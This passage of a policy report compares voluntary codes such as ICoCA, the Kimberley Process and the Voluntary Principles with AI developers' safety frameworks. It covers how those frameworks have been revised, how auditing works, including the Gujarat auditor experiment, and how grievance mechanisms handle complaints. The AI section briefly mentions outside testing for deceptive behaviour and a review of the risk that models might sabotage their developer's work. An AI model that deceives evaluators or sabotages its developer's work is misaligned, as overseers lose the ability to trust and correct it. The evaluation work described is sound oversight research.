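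The widest study of who controls such schemes is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent ten years examining 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives. It concluded that the initiatives tended to entrench corporate power. It found that they seldom gave the people they were supposed to protect a role in governing them, that NGOs that took part became less able to confront companies, and that many initiatives adopted narrow or weak standards. ICoCA is open to the criticism that it leaves out the people it is supposed to protect, since its four civil society seats go to people from organisations, who may not speak for those living beside a guarded site.

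In a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, MSI Integrity accepted that the schemes could be "important and necessary venues for learning, dialogue, and trust-building", but warned against relying on them to protect human rights. It did not call for abolishing them.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and MSI Integrity published a series of replies. One of them, *Time to Bury MSIs? Not So Fast*, pointed out that the pandemic and the protests against racism had exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance as well. That is a fair reminder that the alternative to a flawed code may be a government that does nothing. Other contributors wanted firmer obligations. Christie Miedema's *Binding Brands to Create Change*, which opened the series according to MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs*, favoured agreements that bind companies. The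 contributors disagreed mostly about what should replace or supplement the codes, and much less about whether companies had too much influence over them.

### How exact AI safety frameworks are

AI developers' safety frameworks have no pillars. Each company writes, interprets and revises its own rules. The White House Accord may eventually produce common standards, but its signatories are to work those out among themselves.

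*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examines what twelve of these documents commit companies to. It scores each one on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 judgements. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best of the twelve companies' practices on each criterion, so a company at the median could triple its score without inventing anything. The gap was largest for internal governance, where the median was 20% and copying the best practices would give 75%. For measuring risk, copying them would give only 39%, which suggests that the methods themselves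 may be immature.

The low scores come largely from inexact wording. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can keep that promise without pausing. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

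These scores measure what companies promise, not what they do. A company may have excellent safeguards despite a vague framework, or may ignore a detailed one. So Anthropic's 34% is compatible with the 80% that Wang and colleagues gave it on the White House commitments, where a company can score well by keeping modest promises.

The benchmark is also demanding. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from an earlier paper by some of the same people. That paper drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for AI would give less weight to the total scores. The finding about wording would still hold, because anyone can see that "may consider" commits a company to little.

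Exact promises can also be costly. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the framework that developer has published, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers may well prefer vague promises because violations are harder to prove.

### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic has revised its framework most often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.0, in February, made the biggest change. Anthropic had previously committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes about the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following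 them unilaterally".

The difference is clear in the part about AI that could do the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even the best-funded states could not use or steal their models to cause catastrophic harm. Its own promises include ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its AI development and several other measures, but a company could complete them all without meeting that recommendation.

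Anthropic gives a serious reason for the change. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Critics object that a promise is most useful when it becomes hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it broke no procedural rule. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so employees and supporters of voluntary regulation who had relied on the earlier text could reasonably have expected that it was meant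 specifically to withstand competition.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow in practice. But it worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Some of the new promises depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. To tell whether Anthropic had broken the promise, an outsider would have to know how far along every rival was and what Anthropic believed about them.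 Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in such a situation.

The new policy is fairly exact about procedure, but it makes it harder than before to say how much risk would oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and sharing the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. A late report would be easy to spot, so the revision makes it easier to check whether Anthropic reports on risk.

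Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Outside critics may therefore not see a change until then, whereas Kimberley's ninety days' notice gives opponents time to organise.

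OpenAI had earlier allowed its rules to depend on what rivals did. Before April 2025 it had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

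These conditions are better than none, and outsiders could check whether the public admission was made. Staying ahead of the rival is weaker protection than it sounds, because a company can be more careful than a reckless competitor and still not be careful enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, calls its structure more sensible than that of the old one. But it also says the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

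The 2025 revision also moved the risk of political manipulation out of OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework and left it to the company's terms of service. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European requirements, has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation". The EU's code of practice names the same risk, so OpenAI probably added the tier because of the law. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

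Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. In the second, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do little for society if only one company uses them. The latest revision made the framework stricter. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, the company now starts to assess and reduce certain risks at an earlier stage. It also sets a higher standard of security against misuse, with added protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

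Revisions don't always weaken a framework, and developers need to be able to make them, since nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders struggle to tell weakening from sensible updating. They also warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. If each company may relax its rules when another does, one careless developer can loosen everybody's rules without any company breaking a promise.

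A shared code could address the problem that all three companies describe, because members would accept the same limits together, as governments did in the Kimberley Process. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether that case was good enough. It suggests eventually doing this through regulation, with independent bodies enforcing voluntary standards in the meantime.

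## Audits, certification and peer review

Anthropic suggests that third parties judge how safely AI developers work, and the reliability of those judgments depends a good deal on who chooses and pays the third parties. None of the organizations behind the older codes has properly tested whether its examiners report what they find. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose and paid factory auditors and then checked the auditors' readings.

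### How SGA Security keeps its certificate

SGA Security operates in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. ICoCA renewed the company's certificate on 1 October 2025, and the new one expires on 30 September 2028 (ICoCA, 2025), so the company has to requalify every three years.

A company in SGA's position first hires a certifier, whose auditors compare the way it runs its business with one of the three recognised standards. The company chooses the certifier and pays the bill. To keep out lax certifiers, ICoCA accepts only those that hold approval from an accreditation body, which is in effect an auditor of auditors. A certifier can qualify in two ways:

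- **Accreditation to the security standard itself.** The accreditation body regularly checks that the certifier applies the standard properly. Five certifiers on ICoCA's list have this.
- **General accreditation.** The accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, but does not check its work against the security standard. ICoCA runs its own competency checks, which include interviews with the certifier's staff. Ten certifiers qualify this way.

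ICoCA encourages the ten to obtain the stronger accreditation, but only three accreditation bodies, in Britain, Colombia and France, offer it for ISO 18788. The British body, UKAS, has written guidance for this industry, *CIS 10 Certification of the Management Systems of Private Security Companies*, which draws on pilot assessments and highlights what certifiers need to watch for.

Once the company has its outside certificate, ICoCA examines its policies and procedures against the Code. The company must then file a self-assessment every year. ICoCA's *2020 Company Self-Assessment* (2021) reports that 94 of 105 companies filed, and that the association terminated the membership of seven for failing to do so. Its *2021 Company Self-Assessment* (2022) reports that only four of 98 did not file, and all four had already said they were leaving. Companies clearly take the duty to file seriously,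 but they are still reporting on themselves.

ICoCA's *Monitoring* describes its other sources of information: round-the-clock tracking of news in several languages, a network of more than forty civil society organisations, and site visits, some planned and others in response to complaints or known problems.

ICoCA has little money for visits. It had no more than ten full-time employees in 2024, and its companies now operate in 106 territories. It spent 77,000 Swiss francs on travel in 2024, which was less than 4% of its costs and down from 134,000 in 2023, so its staff must do most of their monitoring from Geneva. But ICoCA depends less on the companies it monitors than a certifier does. Company dues and joining fees supplied 39% of its revenue in 2024 and governments supplied 54%, whereas a certifier's whole fee comes from the client it is examining.

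### Good files and bad guards

Human rights researchers Sorcha MacLeod and Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt argued in the *Business and Human Rights Journal* in 2019 that these audits of management systems check paperwork more than conduct. An auditor can confirm most of what the standards require, such as training records and incident logs, without leaving the office.

Suppose a company's guards beat trespassers and never record it. An auditor who sees a short, tidy incident log may count it in the company's favour. To learn about the beatings, the auditor would have to talk to people outside the site, who may be afraid to speak and whom the company has no reason to introduce.

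The wording of ICoCA's certificates supports the criticism. In SGA's certificate, ICoCA vouches for the company's "systems and policies". On one of its web pages about certification, ICoCA goes further and promises clients that a certified company's "procedures and practices" comply with the Code. A client who reads only that page could easily think that certification had included observing guards at work.

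Paperwork audits may still be useful. Potoski and Prakash linked ISO 14001 certification to better compliance with pollution law, and those certificates also came from audits of management systems. Nobody has published a comparable study of certified and uncertified security companies.

There are some signs that ICoCA now pays more attention to conduct. It keeps a running count of "compliance concerns", problems that its monitoring has raised about particular companies. ICoCA (2023) listed 16 since the association opened, of which three were about misconduct by personnel and ten were about management and governance. ICoCA's summary for 2025 lists 39, with 15 about misconduct. So 12 of the 23 concerns added since the 2023 count were about misconduct, compared with three of the first 16.

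This is consistent with ICoCA getting better at finding misconduct. But the number of companies also grew quickly over the period, and their guards may have behaved worse. The figures also vary by source, with 13 active concerns in the 2025 summary and seven in the annual report, which covers the year to October.

### The review at North Mara

ICoCA has answered its critics most directly by visiting the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania in December 2024. It calls the visit its first field-based review, but it had listed site visits among its methods since at least January 2023, so "first" presumably refers to the depth of the review. In April 2024, UN human rights experts had sent a letter about alleged abuses at the mine, and the letter referred to the certified company that held the security contract. ICoCA does not name the company in its published account.

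The reviewers spoke to guards, mine managers, public security forces, community police, civil society groups and local community representatives. They found no credible evidence implicating the company in human rights abuses, and concluded that its work at the mine did not violate the Code. An audit of the company's files could not have supported these findings, because they depend partly on what people outside the company said.

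At North Mara, ICoCA looked only at the private guards and how they fitted into the mine's security, and did not investigate the police. This is a serious limit because RAID, a British group that has documented violence around the mine for years, attributes most of the killings to police who help to guard it. The private company may well have behaved properly at a site where people were still being shot, and in that case the Code offers the victims little.

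The reviewers also began talking to people before arriving, so the company had time to prepare. Their detailed report and recommendations went to the security company and to Barrick, which runs the mine. The public got about a page in the annual report. People who live near North Mara therefore know that ICoCA cleared the company, but cannot examine the evidence or tell whether the company acted on the recommendations. ICoCA has agreed to go back and document in more detail the efforts to ensure responsible security there.

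### When members examine one another

Governments in the Kimberley Process review one another instead of using outside auditors. They visit in teams that usually include someone from the diamond industry and someone from an NGO. The team checks how the host controls stones from mine to export and whether its statistics are consistent. Unlike ICoCA's certifiers, the NGO member has no commercial reason to please the party under review.

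The host government, however, has a good deal of control over a review mission. Under the scheme's core text, the host must consent to the mission and to its size, membership and terms of reference. The team sends its report to the chair and the host within three weeks. The report and the host's comments then go on a restricted part of the scheme's website, and participants and observers are supposed to keep compliance matters strictly confidential. The report is therefore not intended for outsiders, such as jewellers who want to know whether a country's certificates are reliable.

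Peer review has nevertheless found serious problems. In 2004 a mission to the Republic of Congo found that the country was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. In 2009 another team found smuggling and violence by soldiers in Zimbabwe's Marange fields, and the public learned of its findings because somebody leaked the report. In both cases others had already raised concerns. The missions are therefore good evidence that a team of officials and NGOs can confirm a suspected problem, but weaker evidence that a routine visit would discover one, particularly since every government on a team knows that it will be reviewed too.

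The Voluntary Principles require less. A member gives a short talk to fellow members, and nobody has to visit a mine or oilfield to check what it tells them. The Initiative used to call this verification and now calls it an implementation review, a more accurate name. Each year, members also write a report for the Initiative and make some public statement about their efforts. The meetings are confidential, and participants may not quote one another outside them.

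Companies say this confidentiality lets them admit more, and they are probably right. A security manager who describes a shooting to a room of competitors and NGOs may get useful advice, and would say much less if the account might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But the NGOs cannot tell the affected village what they heard, and investors cannot tell which members are frank and which are evasive. Oxfam eventually left the Initiative over its lack of independent assurance.

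### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

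But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480, while doing the job properly at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. Evidently many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old system, and put the other 233, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

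1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

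The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and dividing the result by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose water readings averaged 0.4 standard deviations too low and whose air readings averaged 0.2 too low would score −0.3.

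Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit, where the auditors had reported 7%. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose values that would pass without attracting attention.

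The next table covers all eight air and water pollutants. The figures for the new system are approximate because they are sums of coefficients from the paper's regression.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Auditors | Backchecks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

The new rules therefore eliminated about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better auditors. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the backcheck readings, gives a result in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive by itself.

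About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small and could have been chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which overstates the evidence for an effect on air. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 but remained statistically significant.

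The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

The main reason for caution in applying the Gujarat result to voluntary codes is that the scheme belonged to a state regulator, which could make plants accept an auditor they had not chosen and could shut them down over what the auditor found. ICoCA has no such power, and a security company that disliked its assigned auditor could leave. Even in Gujarat, around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how to get honest reports from auditors, but much weaker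 evidence that such reports would change how members of a voluntary code behave.

The study also can't show which of the four rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. Auditors at old-system plants also became more accurate after one of their clients had received a backcheck, which suggests that backchecks helped too. Duflo and colleagues think the rules depended on one another, because a higher fee without backchecks would leave room for bribes, and backchecks would do little while auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

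The study convinced the regulator. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, reports that the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work in January 2015.

### Who examines AI developers

So far, most outside scrutiny of AI developers has consisted of testing what their models can do. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both government bodies, have tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research look for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, and commercial firms test for particular risks under contract. An audit in the sense used here would also compare the company's conduct with what it had promised.

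The developer usually decides which examiners to invite, how long they have and what they can see. Examiners might get ordinary access to the model, a version with fewer safeguards, or the model's private reasoning as well. They rarely get the model's weights or unrestricted access to the company's internal documents.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 is an example of such an arrangement. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR background information that ordinary users could not get. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it did not apply to its other published reports. METR probably learned more than it would have from outside, but OpenAI could veto what METR told its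 readers.

OpenAI set out its general practice that November. It offers to pay outside assessors or subsidize their use of its models, regardless of what they find, and checks their work for confidential material and factual errors before they publish it. Making payment independent of the result is a safeguard, but it does not solve the problem in Gujarat, where an auditor's income depended on whether the plant hired it again.

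A review of a company's safety argument comes closer to an audit. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, including material withheld from the public version. METR published an assessment, agreeing with the overall conclusion but criticising some of the reasoning. In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews of its risk reports in some circumstances. Anthropic would appoint the reviewers itself, and they could not have major conflicts of interest.

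AI also has a management-system standard, ISO 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier had certified it under the standard. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt's criticism of security audits applies here almost unchanged. The certificate shows that a company has policies, responsible managers and a procedure for dealing with risks, but a certified company's model could still help someone build a weapon.

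Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, and many co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels for grading such examinations in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the fourth is continuous checking that would catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They also want rules to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

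A scale like this would help readers because "audited" can mean anything from a week of testing to months inside a company. But it would not ensure honest reports, because an auditor with any level of access could still write a lenient one to keep the contract.

European rules go further than the voluntary arrangements. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The company still picks the evaluator, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and to fine the developer. This is the AI arrangement closest to Gujarat's, because a public body can send its own examiner and act on the result.

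### What the Accord's auditors would lack

The six companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026. The published terms include none of the four Gujarat rules.

| Safeguard | Gujarat experiment | ICoCA certifiers | Accord auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company picks the auditor | Yes, at random | No | No |
| The auditor's fee comes from a common fund | Yes | No | Not in the terms |
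| A second team repeats some of the work | Yes, 20% of readings | Partly: ICoCA reviews policies and visits some sites | Not in the terms |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Yes, in the second year | No | Not in the terms |
| Someone can penalise the company | State regulator | ICoCA, up to expulsion | Nobody, under the Accord |

Even ICoCA's certifiers have some supervision, since an accreditation body checks them and ICoCA can refuse their certificates. The Accord requires the auditor to be independent but gives no one the job of deciding whether it is.

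Two of the Gujarat rules, random assignment of auditors and pay for accuracy, would be hard to copy for frontier AI. The researchers in Gujarat could draw on dozens of audit firms, but very few organisations can examine a frontier model, and several of them already work with the companies they would audit. Auditors can be paid for accuracy only if there is a correct answer to check their findings against. There is one, at least roughly, for a pollution reading, but two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

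A common fund would be easier. The six companies could pay into one under a formula agreed in advance, and the government's AI task force, or a body it trusts, could hire the auditors with the money. No company could then threaten to take its business elsewhere. Backchecks are also feasible for the tests in an audit. A government institute could pick a fifth of the auditor's tests at random, rerun them on the same version of the model and compare the scores. The auditor would have to keep exact records of each test, and the company would have to keep that version of the model available, but neither would need to publish anything that helped an attacker.

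## Complaints from people who were harmed

Even an honest, well-paid auditor visits for a few days and mostly meets people the company has chosen. A farmer beaten by a guard last month could tell the auditor more, and probably also wants an apology or help with the hospital bill. A code can gather this information and help the farmer by including a grievance mechanism, a procedure that lets people who say they were harmed complain and obtain a remedy.

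### The UN's eight criteria

The usual yardstick is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. Shift's *Pillar 3* reproduces the text on remedies and the commentary. Under Principle 30, codes like these should give affected people a way to complain when they believe a member has broken its commitments. Principle 31 sets eight criteria for the mechanism:

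- Legitimate: the people it serves trust it, and neither side can interfere with its fair conduct.
- Accessible: they know it exists and get help with obstacles such as language, cost, distance and fear of reprisal.
- Predictable: the procedure is public, with a rough time limit for each stage.
- Equitable: complainants can get the information and advice they need to argue on fair terms.
- Transparent: both sides hear how the case is going, and the public learns enough to judge how well the mechanism works.
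- Rights-compatible: the outcomes respect internationally recognised human rights.
- A source of continuous learning: those who run it use complaints to prevent later harm.
- Based on engagement and dialogue: a company consults the people affected and settles complaints by agreement.

The criterion on dialogue applies only to companies' own mechanisms. A company cannot fairly judge complaints against itself, so someone independent should decide any case that needs a ruling.

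Rights-compatibility is the only criterion that concerns what the complainant receives. A mechanism could therefore meet most of the criteria and still leave nearly all complainants without compensation.

### A complaint to ICoCA, step by step

A guide for civil society groups, ICoCA and DCAF's *Collecting, Documenting & Reporting on Private Security* (2021), includes an example of a serious case. A guard in a residential neighbourhood fires at alleged thieves, and a stray bullet paralyses a three-year-old boy. His parents complain to the company and hear nothing. If the company belongs to ICoCA, they can complain to the association. ICoCA's *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020) describes what should happen next:

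1. The parents, or someone acting for them, name the company, describe what happened and where and when, and declare that the account is true. If they fear reprisals, they can withhold their names and give a representative's contact details.
2. ICoCA's staff check whether the facts, if true, would break the Code. They turn away frivolous complaints and those purely about contracts or employment.
3. Since the shooting may be a crime, the staff look for an authority that could prosecute it. The complaint then waits while the Board decides whether to refer the case.
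4. The staff examine the company's own complaints procedure, which the Code requires to be fair and accessible. If they think it could settle the matter, they have 30 days to explain the parents' options.
5. If the procedure looks inadequate, as the company's silence suggests, the Board can recommend improvements. Within 60 days ICoCA offers the parents its own help in reaching a settlement, an outside mediator acceptable to both sides, or information about other routes, including the courts.

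ICoCA can extend both time limits. It also accepts reports from people who were not harmed themselves but have reason to believe that a company has broken the Code or is about to. It raises these reports with the company under its monitoring rules.

In response to the parents' claim, ICoCA mainly examines whether the company's procedure is fair. It does not rule on whether the guard was justified in firing. It could look into the shooting separately as part of its monitoring and ask the company to change its practices, but this would not pay for the boy's care. Under its articles, ICoCA cannot impose an award on either side, though it can suspend a company that refuses to cooperate.

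The articles also let the Board treat a complaint as "addressed" once the two sides have taken it to a suitable procedure, which may be long before the family receives anything. A count of addressed complaints would therefore overstate the number of remedies.

Everyone involved must promise in writing to keep the case confidential. The procedures provide for a public register giving each complaint's date, the company's name, the alleged violation and how the process ended, unless the Board decides otherwise. ICoCA's *Interpretative Guidance* (2020) also promised a public report or statement naming the company at the end of each case.

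ICoCA does fairly well on predictability because it has published its steps and time limits. It does less well on equity because its staff must stay neutral and may not advise either side. The parents would have to find their own adviser, while the company could use its lawyers.

### Fifty-seven complaints

ICoCA's web pages give these totals:

| Year | Complaints that year | Complaints since the start | Of these, alleging a Code violation |
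|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 45 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 48 | 10 (members only) |
| 2025 | 14 | 57 | 19 |

The figures for 2024 come from ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* and the others from its monitoring summaries, and they do not quite agree. Subtracting the 14 complaints of 2025 from the total of 57 leaves 43, two fewer than the association had already counted in 2023. ICoCA's annual report (2025), which covers the year to October, gives nine complaints, plus nine that the association rejected because they were about organisations other than private security companies.

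ICoCA does not report outcomes with any of these totals, so they do not show whether any complainant received an apology or a payment. In its summary for 2025, ICoCA lists labour disputes, such as unpaid salaries, among the subjects of complaints, so some complaints probably came from guards rather than from people they had harmed.

Fourteen complaints could come from 14 incidents in which every victim complained, or from 1,400 in which one victim in a hundred did. ICoCA warns companies about this problem in its guidance. A fall in complaints may mean that conduct has improved, that the procedure has become harder to use, or that someone has intimidated the complainants.

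People who were harmed may not know whom to complain about. Private guards and police often work in mixed teams, and ICoCA and DCAF note that people may struggle to tell them apart. A victim who doesn't know which company employed the guard can't easily fill in a form that asks for the company's name. Lack of trust may also deter complaints. The Rainforest Alliance (2023), which runs a certification scheme for farms, found that many certificate holders received no complaints from the people their procedures were meant for, and suggested this as a possible reason.

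The rise from five complaints to 14 is just as hard to interpret. ICoCA says its company membership has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022, so new members alone are unlikely to explain the increase. Guards may have behaved worse, or more people may have heard of ICoCA, which has begun training local groups to document abuses. A survey of households near guarded sites could help settle this by asking whether a guard had harmed anyone and where, if anywhere, the victim complained.

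### Death threats at Yanacocha

For most of their history, the Voluntary Principles had no procedure that a villager could use directly. Only participants could raise a concern about another participant, according to a guide by the human rights federation FIDH. If direct talks failed, the complaining member wrote to the steering committee, and the accused member had 30 days to reply. Before further consultations could begin, the committee had to agree by consensus that the information was reliable and that the consultations would strengthen the scheme. The consultations were confidential, and the matter could then go to the Plenary.

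The grounds for complaint were also narrow. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Participation Criteria* (2021) required a concern to be about a member's "sustained lack of efforts" to implement the Principles, and a single shooting, however serious, does not obviously meet that test.

The best-documented complaint came from Cajamarca, Peru, where the American company Newmont managed the Yanacocha gold mine. In late 2006, Marco Arana and Mirtha Vásquez of GRUFIDES, an organisation working for communities near the mine, received anonymous death threats and were secretly filmed. According to Oxfam America, Peruvian journalists found that people with ties to Forza, a security firm Newmont had hired, were involved in the surveillance.

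Oxfam America, which belonged to the scheme, filed a complaint and in 2007 entered a mediated dialogue with Newmont. The mediation took two years. Newmont agreed to commission an independent review of security at the mine and to publish the review's main findings and recommendations unedited, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Comprehensive review of Minera Yanacocha's policies*. Oxfam America's *Oxfam calls on mining company to respect human rights* reports that the reviewers recommended that the mine consider dropping a private security contractor and talk more with local communities.

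The complaint produced more public information than the scheme's reviews normally do. But the agreement was for a review of the company's security arrangements, not for an investigation into who had threatened Arana and Vásquez or for compensation. They also needed an international NGO to take up their case.

Conflict continued in Cajamarca, where the police killings that Freeman mentions took place in 2012. In 2016 a fact-finding team examined a dispute between Newmont and a local farming family. RESOLVE's *Leading an independent fact-finding mission in Peru* (2016) reports that the team found no evidence of human rights abuse and that Newmont had generally followed the Principles, with specific gaps. One gap was that the mine had not used its own grievance mechanism in this dispute, a finding quoted in *Newmont’s own investigation shows it violated international standards, and its own*.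 Vásquez, by then the family's lawyer, argued that the company's reliance on the courts had exposed the family to abuses. Newmont paid for the mission, though RESOLVE says the money did not depend on the outcome.

The procedure has changed since then. Under its June 2026 rules, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's Board decides whether to act on an alleged failure to follow the Principles, including a failure of a company's policies or systems. The rules list members and the secretariat as examples of who may alert the Board, so others may be able to as well. But a community isn't guaranteed a hearing before the Board and must normally start with the company's own procedure.

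Neither the Kimberley Process nor the Montreux Document has a body that can hear victims' complaints. Under the Kimberley Process, a digger beaten by soldiers in a diamond field can ask an NGO to raise the matter with governments. Under Montreux, victims have to rely on national courts, which Buckland and Burdzy found hard for them to access.

### Staff, companies and outsiders in AI

An AI developer's staff, the company itself, or people outside it might report that the developer has caused harm or broken a promise. As of late 2026, staff have the clearest way to do so.

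Departing OpenAI employees used to risk losing equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this practice after a public outcry in May 2024. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked developers in an open letter to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the officer in charge of the policy.

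Since January 2026, California law has protected employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees rely mainly on general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but dangerous AI work may be legal. The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025 for people with inside knowledge of a developer.

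Companies' reports about their own incidents are less dependable. The four steps in the White House Accord do not include telling anyone about an incident. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but otherwise a company largely decides what to disclose, when and to whom. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on the press, so they miss incidents that journalists haven't heard about.

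Outsiders who want redress have the least recourse. They can write to the company, go to a regulator or sue. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act, but the authority uses complaints to guide enforcement and does not award compensation.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

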